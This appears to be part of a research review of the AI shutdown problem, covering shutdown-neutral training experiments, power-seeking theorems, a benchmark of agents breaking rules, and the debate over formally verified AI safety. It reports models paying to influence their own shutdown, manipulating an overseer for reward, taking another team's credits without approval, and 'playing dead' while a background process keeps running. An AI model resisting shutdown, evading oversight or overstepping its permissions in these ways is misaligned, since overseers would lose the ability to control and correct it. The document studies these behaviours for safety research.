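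| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents fell about a quarter short of the maximum on both scores. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so this doesn't contradict it. Surprisingly, the DReST agents were more useful on new gridworlds than the default agents, which had done better on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting. However, usefulness compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length, so the result does not show that the DReST agents collected more coins.

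### Language models that choose when to stop

The same team also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on 400 written descriptions of coin-collecting choices. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, it scored 1.00 for usefulness and 0.97 for neutrality. Cullen and colleagues then gave it 100 prompts in which it could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained with the default reward. But a coin toss would produce about the same rate, so the model might have learned to answer at random.

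In October 2026 the team announced that some of its earlier language-model results were partly due to the order in which prompts listed the options. It reran the experiments with four larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

The new training set has 2,048 prompts. In one of them, the model has to analyse a dataset and can choose both when it stops and how good the analysis is. If it stops after 50,000 steps, the analysis can score 5 or 3, and if it stops after 100,000, it can score 9 or 7. DReST rewards the model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9 and for avoiding the 3 and the 7.

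On 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task, all four models had a usefulness of at least 0.99. Their neutrality ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, while models trained with the default reward scored no more than 0.06. The team estimated neutrality from eight answers per prompt. With so few answers, even a model that chose between two options with equal probability would score only about 0.90, so the best of the four was close to the optimum.

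The out-of-distribution test checked the rule against accepting a lower score at every length to influence shutdown. In one prompt, the model has a 65 per cent chance of stopping early with a score of 3 and a 35 per cent chance of stopping late with a score of 9. It can spend time writing a script that raises the chance of stopping late to 75 per cent, but its score then falls to 1 if it stops early and 7 if it stops late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent that follows the rule should always decline because the score is lower at both lengths. A second set of prompts offered a smaller gain in expected score, usually about 0.4. The table shows how often each model accepted lower scores to influence its shutdown.

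| Model | Main test: default / DReST | Small gain: default / DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

DReST made every model pay less often, even though none had trained on prompts with uncertain shutdown times. But the rule requires that they never pay, and on the main test they still paid in at least two-thirds of their answers.

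Randomness alone doesn't explain the reduction, because it would move every rate towards 50 per cent, and two of the models fell below that on the small-gain prompts. The DReST models still took the action at least 95 per cent of the time when it improved their scores with no downside, and at most 8 per cent of the time when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length.

These results are a problem for one step of Thornley's argument. The models mostly chose at random between lengths, yet they usually gave something up to change the odds. Thornley expects competent agents to avoid this because ordinary training penalizes waste. That assumption is mostly false for these four models, though more capable ones may be more consistent. The models were also only answering questions about an imagined shutdown, and the team plans to test agents that carry out real tasks on a computer.

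### Can language models choose at random?

POST requires random choices, and language models are bad at making them on request. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. The models correctly identified an even split as the best strategy but hardly ever inspected some of the servers. An attacker who noticed the pattern would succeed 97 to 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent against a truly random patrol.

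Higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's output more varied, did not solve the problem. When a Qwen3 model had to pick a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning beforehand, it chose 42 every time. Models' choices were much closer to random before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning makes the bias worse. Large enough models sampled correctly when the prompt gave them a random number to convert into a choice.

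Gu and colleagues also found that a model's choice can depend on where an option appears in the list. This can mislead a test of neutrality, because a model that always picks the first option looks perfectly random if half the prompts list the short run first and half list the long run first. In the October experiments, the team therefore compared answers to prompts in a single order with answers to prompts split evenly between two orders. Neutrality was at most 0.06 lower in the single order, so nearly all of the randomness remained when the order was fixed.

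The sampling problem is thus less serious for DReST than it first appears. Gu and colleagues asked models to follow a stated distribution, while DReST changes the model's weights until its choices vary. Thornley's argument also doesn't need an even split, since an agent that chooses the longer run 70 per cent of the time still lacks a preference in his sense. The problem remains if an agent has to choose at random in situations unlike its training, where it may revert to its earlier behaviour.

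### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. He compares them to a tax evader who reasons that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, and so should not pay. The evader overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each possible run length but ignores that it could bring about a longer, more productive run.

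If a short run in a gridworld yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that chooses between them with equal probability collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. This loss grows without limit as the long run's yield increases, but with two run lengths it is never more than half of what the agent would collect by always choosing the better run.

Thornley answers a similar charge of faulty reasoning by distinguishing the agent from the evader. The evader makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's complaint is about the people the agent works for, who may well want the longer run.

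A better reply is that agents in the real world would not choose their own lifespan at random. Under a stronger version of the never-pay rule, which Thornley derives from a few more assumptions, an agent adds up the value of its results at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in between. Taking the dollar now is worth 1 whether or not shutdown comes, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 if shutdown comes and 3 if it doesn't, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

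But an agent that ignores the probabilities can earn less on average. If the investment returned only $1.50, the agent would take the dollar, even though investing would earn about $1.49 on average. Designers could train it to give more weight to longer runs, but the weights would stay the same when the real chance of shutdown changed. In the team's own test, the answer counted as correct also has the lower expected score.

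Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they have not yet measured. A reader of *The shutdown problem*, Thornley's earlier forum article on the proposal, guessed, with little confidence, that any absolute constraint of this kind would be crippling. Thorstad thinks sacrificing usefulness may be unnecessary because the evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown is weak.

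### When resisting costs nothing

The never-pay rule prevents resistance only if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is better for the agent for some trajectory length and no worse for any. Thornley argues that this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

Thornley gives some exceptions. For example, a paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the stop button simply because that is the most convenient site. He proposes having several ways to stop the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

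The problem is harder when the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose that in the paperclip example, the agent would learn from resisting and surviving that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting then yields 10 paperclips rather than 3 at the longer length, but 0 rather than 1 at the shorter one. The never-pay rule doesn't settle whether the agent resists. Under the stronger rule with equal weights, it does resist, because the paperclips at the two lengths add up to 10 if it resists and 4 if it doesn't.

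Thornley replies that surviving after a low-effort attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. In his example, the attempt raises its chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points. The argument seems plausible for a factory robot, but it is less reassuring for a software agent that can edit its own shutdown script, because that agent may need only one command to resist.

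A neutral agent might also create other agents to help with its work, and these could resist shutdown. POST does not rule this out. Nayebi's theorem assumes that these agents inherit the same utilities. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, which would produce more neutral agents. Building a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require the agent to set up a new training process, which people could watch for.

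## Theorems that predict power-seeking

Thornley's proposal guards against agents that resist shutdown because running longer helps them reach their goals. Several theorems are meant to show how common such agents would be. In these theorems, for most goals an agent could have, it does best by staying switched on and keeping its options open. Like the safety proofs, they start from small finite worlds and depend on assumptions about the environment and the agent, so their warnings need the same scrutiny.

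### Counting rewards in a small graph

Suppose a robot at a front door can either switch itself off for good or go inside, where it can stay in the kitchen, the workshop or the garage, or move freely between them. It maximizes its average reward over a very long run, so it picks whichever of the four end states has the highest reward and stays there.

The first row of the table gives a reward function that favours switching off. Each other row swaps the reward for "off" with the reward for one room.

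| Reward function | Off | Kitchen | Workshop | Garage | Robot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Off |
| Swap off and kitchen | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | In the kitchen |
| Swap off and workshop | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | In the workshop |
| Swap off and garage | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | In the garage |

There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states, and six of them give the 10 to "off". Each of those six has three partners, one from each swap. No two of the six share a partner, because the position of the 10 in a partner shows which swap produced it, and undoing that swap restores the original. So switching off is best in six cases and going inside is best in 18.

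In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this for finite MDPs. Even a finite world has infinitely many reward functions, so they count within an "orbit", the set of all ways to rearrange one reward function's values among the states. A result holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many rearrangements as it fails for. They prove that, for any given end state, an agent that maximizes its average reward will avoid that state under most reward functions, provided it could settle in at least one other.

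The theorem applies to the kitchen as much as to "off", since each is best in only a quarter of cases. But the robot can pass through the kitchen on its way to another room, whereas it can't go anywhere after switching off. If its best end state is anything other than "off", it has to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could earn starting from that state, across a range of reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, a robot that is off earns 0.5 on average, while a robot inside can choose the best of three rooms and earns 0.75 on average, so going inside counts as seeking power.

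Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent could seek this modest kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales. To support fears of a catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that agents want enough power to disempower people permanently. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that they have no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

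The count also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the robot's "off" mode offered a choice of ten standby screens, it would contain 10 of the 13 end states and be best for 77 per cent of rearrangements. Thorstad argues that the theorem's supporters must accept either that agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or that agents would see that its states are much the same, which makes counting states a poor guide to what agents will do.

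Supporters could answer that people plausibly reward differences between rooms but not between standby screens. That is reasonable, but it depends on which rewards are likely, and the theorem does not establish that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

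The theorem covers only optimal policies, and agents trained for complex tasks are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. This condition is defined for any procedure that turns an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to other outcomes if rearranging the setting can change its decision from shutdown to one of those outcomes.

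More precisely, suppose there are n rearrangements, each of which turns any setting that favours shutdown into one that favours something else, and suppose the results are all distinct. If a settings in an orbit favour shutdown, at least n × a settings must favour something else. The share that favours shutdown is then at most

a / (a + na) = 1/(n + 1)

The robot at the front door has n = 3, which gives a limit of one quarter. The results have to be distinct because otherwise a few settings that avoid shutdown could be paired with many that favour it.

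This argument works for agents that choose at random, learn from trial and error, or maximize expected utility. It requires a finite list of things to rearrange, but the environment itself can be infinite. However, Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. The argument fails for an agent that always makes the same choice, because no setting can change its decision.

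Their main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the reward is a weighted count of the items the agent holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If an agent that can reach both stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights makes it leave. The original deep Q-network could not learn to leave the first room, so no choice of weights would have retargeted it.

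Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. If so, the theorem would apply more widely as agents improve, whereas many of the safety proofs apply to fewer agents as they become more complex. Their analysis of the game is also partly informal.

### Trained agents in new situations

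Developers don't choose rewards at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for both. They assume that the agent learns a goal in training, represented by its own reward function. The agent's behaviour during training must be optimal for this reward function, but the function need not match the reward the developers used.

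In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent enters a state it never saw in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training has not constrained the rewards its goal assigns to unvisited states, so rearranging those rewards among the states gives another goal that fits the training data just as well. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but if it carries on, it can return to some states repeatedly.

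With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in one state forever is worth ten times that state's reward. Suppose the agent's goal assigns 100 to shutdown and 5 to a state where it could stay. Staying is worth 50, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 1,000 and shutting down is worth 5, so the agent stays. If shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of any of n such states, at most 1/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit favour shutdown, which is at most 10 per cent for nine states.

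Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result, and two of them are especially restrictive. The first is that no reward is negative. If the two rewards were −1 and −2, the agent would lose at most 2 points by shutting down and at least 10 by staying, so it would shut down under either arrangement. Training rewards are often negative, as in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent lost a point at every step. The second assumption is that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training, so the result does not cover an agent that could return to familiar work.

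### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible ones. Without this assumption, the share of goals that favour shutdown is little evidence of how likely an agent is to shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that the assumption is implausible for modern networks.

Thorstad gives the example of an agent that finds an unattended albino snake. It has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, but its training data included no albino snakes. Under the uniform assumption, a goal that favours walking away is no more likely than a matching goal that favours theft, and each additional bad option makes walking away less likely. In practice, networks learn general features such as "snake" and "theft", so a model that has learned to leave garden snakes alone will probably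 leave an albino one alone too. Thorstad expects an agent also to draw on similar cases when it handles unfamiliar shutdown requests.

The objection depends on function approximation. In a table, the entry for an unvisited state can be anything, but a network's shared parameters tie its output for that state to its outputs for the states seen in training. Parameter sharing therefore weakens the proof of power-seeking, as it weakened several safety proofs.

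Counting functions gives the wrong answer in other cases too. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) repeats an example in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 answers get most of the rest wrong, so counting them would wrongly predict that the network will fail on new problems.

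Turner was the lead author of the first two theorems and has since sharply criticized how people use them. His essay attacks the argument that training will probably produce AIs that secretly scheme because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," he writes, citing his own two papers. He also regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. In his view, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so we may learn little about the trained agent from the optimal policy for its reward function.

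Turner does not withdraw the mathematics, and he has said that the theorems remain interesting as statements about agents that plan towards internal goals. He thinks a counting argument could predict what training produces only if it considered how many settings of a network's parameters lead to each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions. He does not argue that alignment is easy, and he still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large-scale projects.

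Defenders of the theorems can accept that networks generalize and still doubt that this makes them safe. A network that generalizes "do not steal" to new situations may also generalize "finish the task", and shutdown interferes with almost any task. Training for general usefulness may therefore favour the retargetable goals that the theorems describe. Thorstad's argument doesn't rule this out, because Thorstad assumes that the agent has learned enough about shutdown requests or human preferences to generalize the right lesson.

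Defenders can also say that the theorems state conditions and do not forecast what developers will build. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are not concerning if the agent is aligned with human interests or if its decisions are not retargetable.

A small change to the counting argument shows how much depends on the equal-likelihood assumption. Suppose each partner that avoids shutdown is at least c times as likely as the goal it came from. The chance that the agent has a goal that favours shutdown is then at most

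1/(1 + cn)

With n = 9, the limit is 10 per cent if c = 1, about 53 per cent if c = 0.1 and about 92 per cent if c = 0.01. The conclusion therefore still holds under some departure from equal likelihood, especially when n is large. But Thorstad in effect holds that c is tiny for seriously harmful goals, and that adding more bad options hardly raises their combined probability. The theorems cannot settle this, because c depends on how training works.

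In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) make the opposite assumption, that the new situation closely resembles the old one. Their first theorem covers nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. If all such agents shut down within N steps on average, agents slightly closer to optimal will shut down within N + 1 steps in any sufficiently similar environment. Their second theorem limits how quickly a language model's chance of shutting down can fall as its inputs move away from those in testing, provided its output changes only gradually as its input changes.

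The first theorem has to exclude agents that do what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". A tiny change to the environment can add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but from which the agent can return, and an agent plays dead by entering that state. For example, a software agent might close its window but leave a process running in the background.

These results are consistent with Krakovna and Kramar's, because one set of theorems applies when the new situation is nearly the same as training and the other applies when it shares no states with training. Most real deployments probably fall between these two cases.

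### Instrumental behaviour in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how often language-model agents break rules because it helps with a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because a team had nearly used up its budget. The agent could scale the service down and request an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involved overriding maintenance controls or disabling a scheduled shutdown.

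Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the final state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After correcting two labels by hand, the researchers counted 86 runs in which it had, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The table shows the rates for six of the versions, each with 210 runs.

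| Version of the task | Took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The agents took the shortcut mostly when it helped. Making a permitted shortcut useless nearly eliminated its use, and blocking the official route raised the rate about ninefold. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. The overall rate slightly overstates rule-breaking, because 18 of the 86 cases came from versions that permitted the shortcut.

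The researchers' review of the records supports this reading. In 74 of the 83 cases where they confirmed that the agent took the shortcut to complete its task, it had tried the official route first. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

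In a follow-up on the three tasks with the highest rates, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

The low overall rate probably doesn't fully depend on models behaving well because they recognized a test. The researchers found clear signs that models had recognized one in only 11 runs, although a model may suspect a test without writing that down. The tasks were also short, with no real users or lasting consequences, so the rates do not estimate how often agents do this in real use.

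These measurements support one premise behind the theorems, that agents choose some actions because they are useful for a goal. They do not test the theorems' main claim, which concerns how behaviour changes across many final goals. The prompt sets a fixed goal for each task in the benchmark, and the versions of a task change the circumstances. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise say that their results do not by themselves confirm that agents with different goals converge on the same means.

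The low rates do not refute the theorems either, because the models had learned rules and norms as well as tasks, and a theorem about how many goals favour shutdown doesn't predict how often a particular trained model will resist being shut down. The earlier experiments in which models kept solving maths problems after a shutdown warning have the same limitation.

A direct test would train many copies of an agent, varying only which outcomes earn which rewards. Researchers could then put every copy in the same unfamiliar situation, offer it the chance to shut down, and measure the fraction that accept. Comparing that fraction with 1/(n + 1) would show whether generalization makes agents accept shutdown more or less often than counting predicts.

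## The dispute over how far to trust formal alignment results

Turner's doubts about how people use his theorems are part of a wider disagreement over how much researchers can learn about real AI systems from mathematical results. Supporters of one research programme want proofs to be a standard requirement for deploying powerful AI. Sceptics expect such proofs to cover little that matters. Other researchers value a theorem mainly for the assumptions it makes explicit, which engineers can test and design around.

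### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure or the system may recognize a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

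They propose that an AI system's outputs take effect only after a check with three parts, which resemble the water tank's abstraction, specification and shield. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | What it provides | A low grade | A high grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A description of how the AI's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
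| Safety specification | A statement of which effects are acceptable | The impressions of human judges | A complete account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification in the model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, but the AI itself can remain a black box. Where possible, the model should over-approximate, allowing for more than can really happen. For example, nobody can model people accurately, so the model may list many things a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier then has to check them all.

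Dalrymple and colleagues give examples ranging from translating computer programs to stabilizing the climate. They accept that all three parts of their approach are hard to build, but argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs at least states them.

### What the British programme funds

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI applications.

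ARIA has since cancelled a planned strand on specialized machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were gaining the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out a revised plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also writes in the plan that international agreement on checking powerful AI in this way has become less likely.

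The agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, though existing projects continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. A further call, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and has a separate team attack the results with AI tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

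One of the programme's aims is to model systems whose states need not be finite or discrete, so it treats extending guarantees beyond small discrete settings as unfinished research. Cybersecurity is a more favourable place to start. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But sceptics mostly accept that formal methods work for software. Their main objection concerns the physical world, so success in cybersecurity would not answer it.

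### The sceptical case and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. In his example, engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but not the physical process of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

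Dickson's second example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus will do would require simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map of just one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

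Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model has to be correct but not exact. For example, the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. Ammann suggests that a virus could be shown to be unable to infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and establishing that none lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is currently too difficult.

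This answers the demand for a complete simulation well, but the check covers only one way of causing harm, and a DNA sequence could instead encode a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues describe both a narrow target, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a much broader one, rejecting any sequence that could help produce substances harmful to health. Dickson's objection has little force against the narrow target, though it is a strong objection to the broad one.

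He also asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. It could contain a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the 2026 plan still lists as an open challenge how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are using.

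Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Commenting on Ammann's article, he complained that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary.

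Ammann concedes much of this, saying the approach could suit electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Yet the approach is also meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people, and another commenter asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology.

Ammann's article proposes a way to avoid this. If the verifier requires proof that an answer is both correct and the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it can send at most one bit of hidden information. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could carry about 10 bits. The commenter asked what share of valuable work such a rule would allow. That share is probably small, since few jobs have a single acceptable result, although Ammann would also accept a looser limit on hidden information.

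### How much a bound on the model's error is worth

In reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe, who now works at ARIA, pointed out that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for allowing for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

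(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. With ε = 0.000001, it is 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps.

Finding ε is difficult. If a model makes no errors in N independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million error-free trials under the same conditions as real use. Those conditions may also change once an AI starts planning with the model. A planner may favour plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them, just as Q-learning tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates.

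Ammann suggests verifying plans over short periods and then checking again. With ε = 0.001, ten steps are safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent. But over a hundred such periods, or 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 37 per cent. Shorter periods therefore help only if engineers use what they observe to correct the model or stop the system in time.

### Theorems as lists of assumptions

Some researchers would accept Hatfield-Dodds's description and still see a benefit, because a problem is easier to examine once it has moved into an explicit model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes this argument about software written by AI agents. Formalizing a problem can expose assumptions and narrow the gap between model and world, but no proof based on the model can certify that the gap has closed, because any formal description of the world is itself a model. This limit does not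 apply when both the world and people's intentions have explicit bounds. A gridworld meets the first condition, because its code is the whole world.

The 2026 thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* treats impossibility results as design specifications. Read this way, Heck and colleagues' theorem about shields implies that a shield which permits some risk must either fix in advance which risks to allow or get more information from the agent. The thesis demonstrates that its own components work together but does not prove that the combination keeps their separate guarantees, and it describes this gap as its most important limitation.

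Nayebi has defended his theorems in similar terms, calling corrigibility a "testable design principle". His *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also says that existing theories of alignment are tailored to toy scenarios so that guarantees can be proved. On this view, a small world is useful for finding out which assumptions a safety argument needs, even if the conclusion does not hold elsewhere.

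Engineers can test some assumptions while a system is running. If the water tank's valve breaks, for example, a monitor could detect that the level is rising faster than the abstraction allows and switch to an emergency controller. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that, for the next two steps, the main controller will stay in a region from which a simpler backup can recover. If the main controller is about to leave that region, the backup takes over.

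Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But these guarantees are conditional, so it is useful to monitor whether their conditions hold. A fault may still appear too late for the backup to act. Monitoring also cannot test an assumption about a network's largest error over inputs the network has not yet received, however clearly the theorem states that assumption.

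### Undecidable for all agents, provable for one

A different argument against formal guarantees comes from the theory of computation. Some questions are undecidable, and the best-known is whether a program will eventually halt. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about P, so H cannot exist.

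Nayebi shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, imagine an agent that runs P and takes a catastrophic action if P halts. A perfect safety checker could determine whether this agent would ever misbehave, and therefore whether P halts, but no algorithm can decide that for every program. Nayebi concludes that overseers have to restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept probabilistic guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response.

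Alfonseca and colleagues had used similar reasoning to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind.

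Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own operation. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Today's language-model agents do write and run code, so the assumption is less far-fetched than it once seemed. But a time limit forces every program to stop. A shield also avoids the problem, because it checks each command to the valve regardless of how the command was computed.

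Proofs about individual systems also have limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed, sound proof system fails to certify some sufficiently complex cases, however much computing power is available. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related impossibility theorem for gatekeepers that vet AI agents. A gatekeeper that admits only systems with a valid proof therefore rejects some safe ones, but this limit does not make it admit unsafe ones. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) concludes that developers should design a system and its proof together, rather than look for a proof after building the system.

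Limiting the number of steps to check, called the horizon, makes the problem decidable. If each step takes a limited time, a computer could in principle try every possible sequence of random choices. In his July 2025 paper, Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a randomized test can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero.

The proof does not establish this, because the test can pass agents that sometimes fail. It runs the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated failure rate is below 25 per cent, so an agent that fails in 1 per cent of runs would normally pass. A stricter threshold would help, but even without the noise, it would take about 4.6 million runs to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

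Sampling an agent's behavior can efficiently give a statistical bound on how often it misbehaves, but no number of ordinary test runs can show that the probability is zero. Suppose an agent guesses the values of 100 yes-or-no variables at random and misbehaves exactly when they satisfy a certain logical formula. Deciding whether it can misbehave means deciding whether the formula has a solution, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such formulas. Exact safety is therefore decidable over a short horizon, but checking it may not be feasible.

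### Checking a trained network

The main obstacle to verifying a trained network with a fixed number of steps is its size. Such a network always finishes its calculation, so undecidability doesn't prevent verification. Berner and colleagues' lower bound doesn't prevent it either, because it concerns learning from samples alone.

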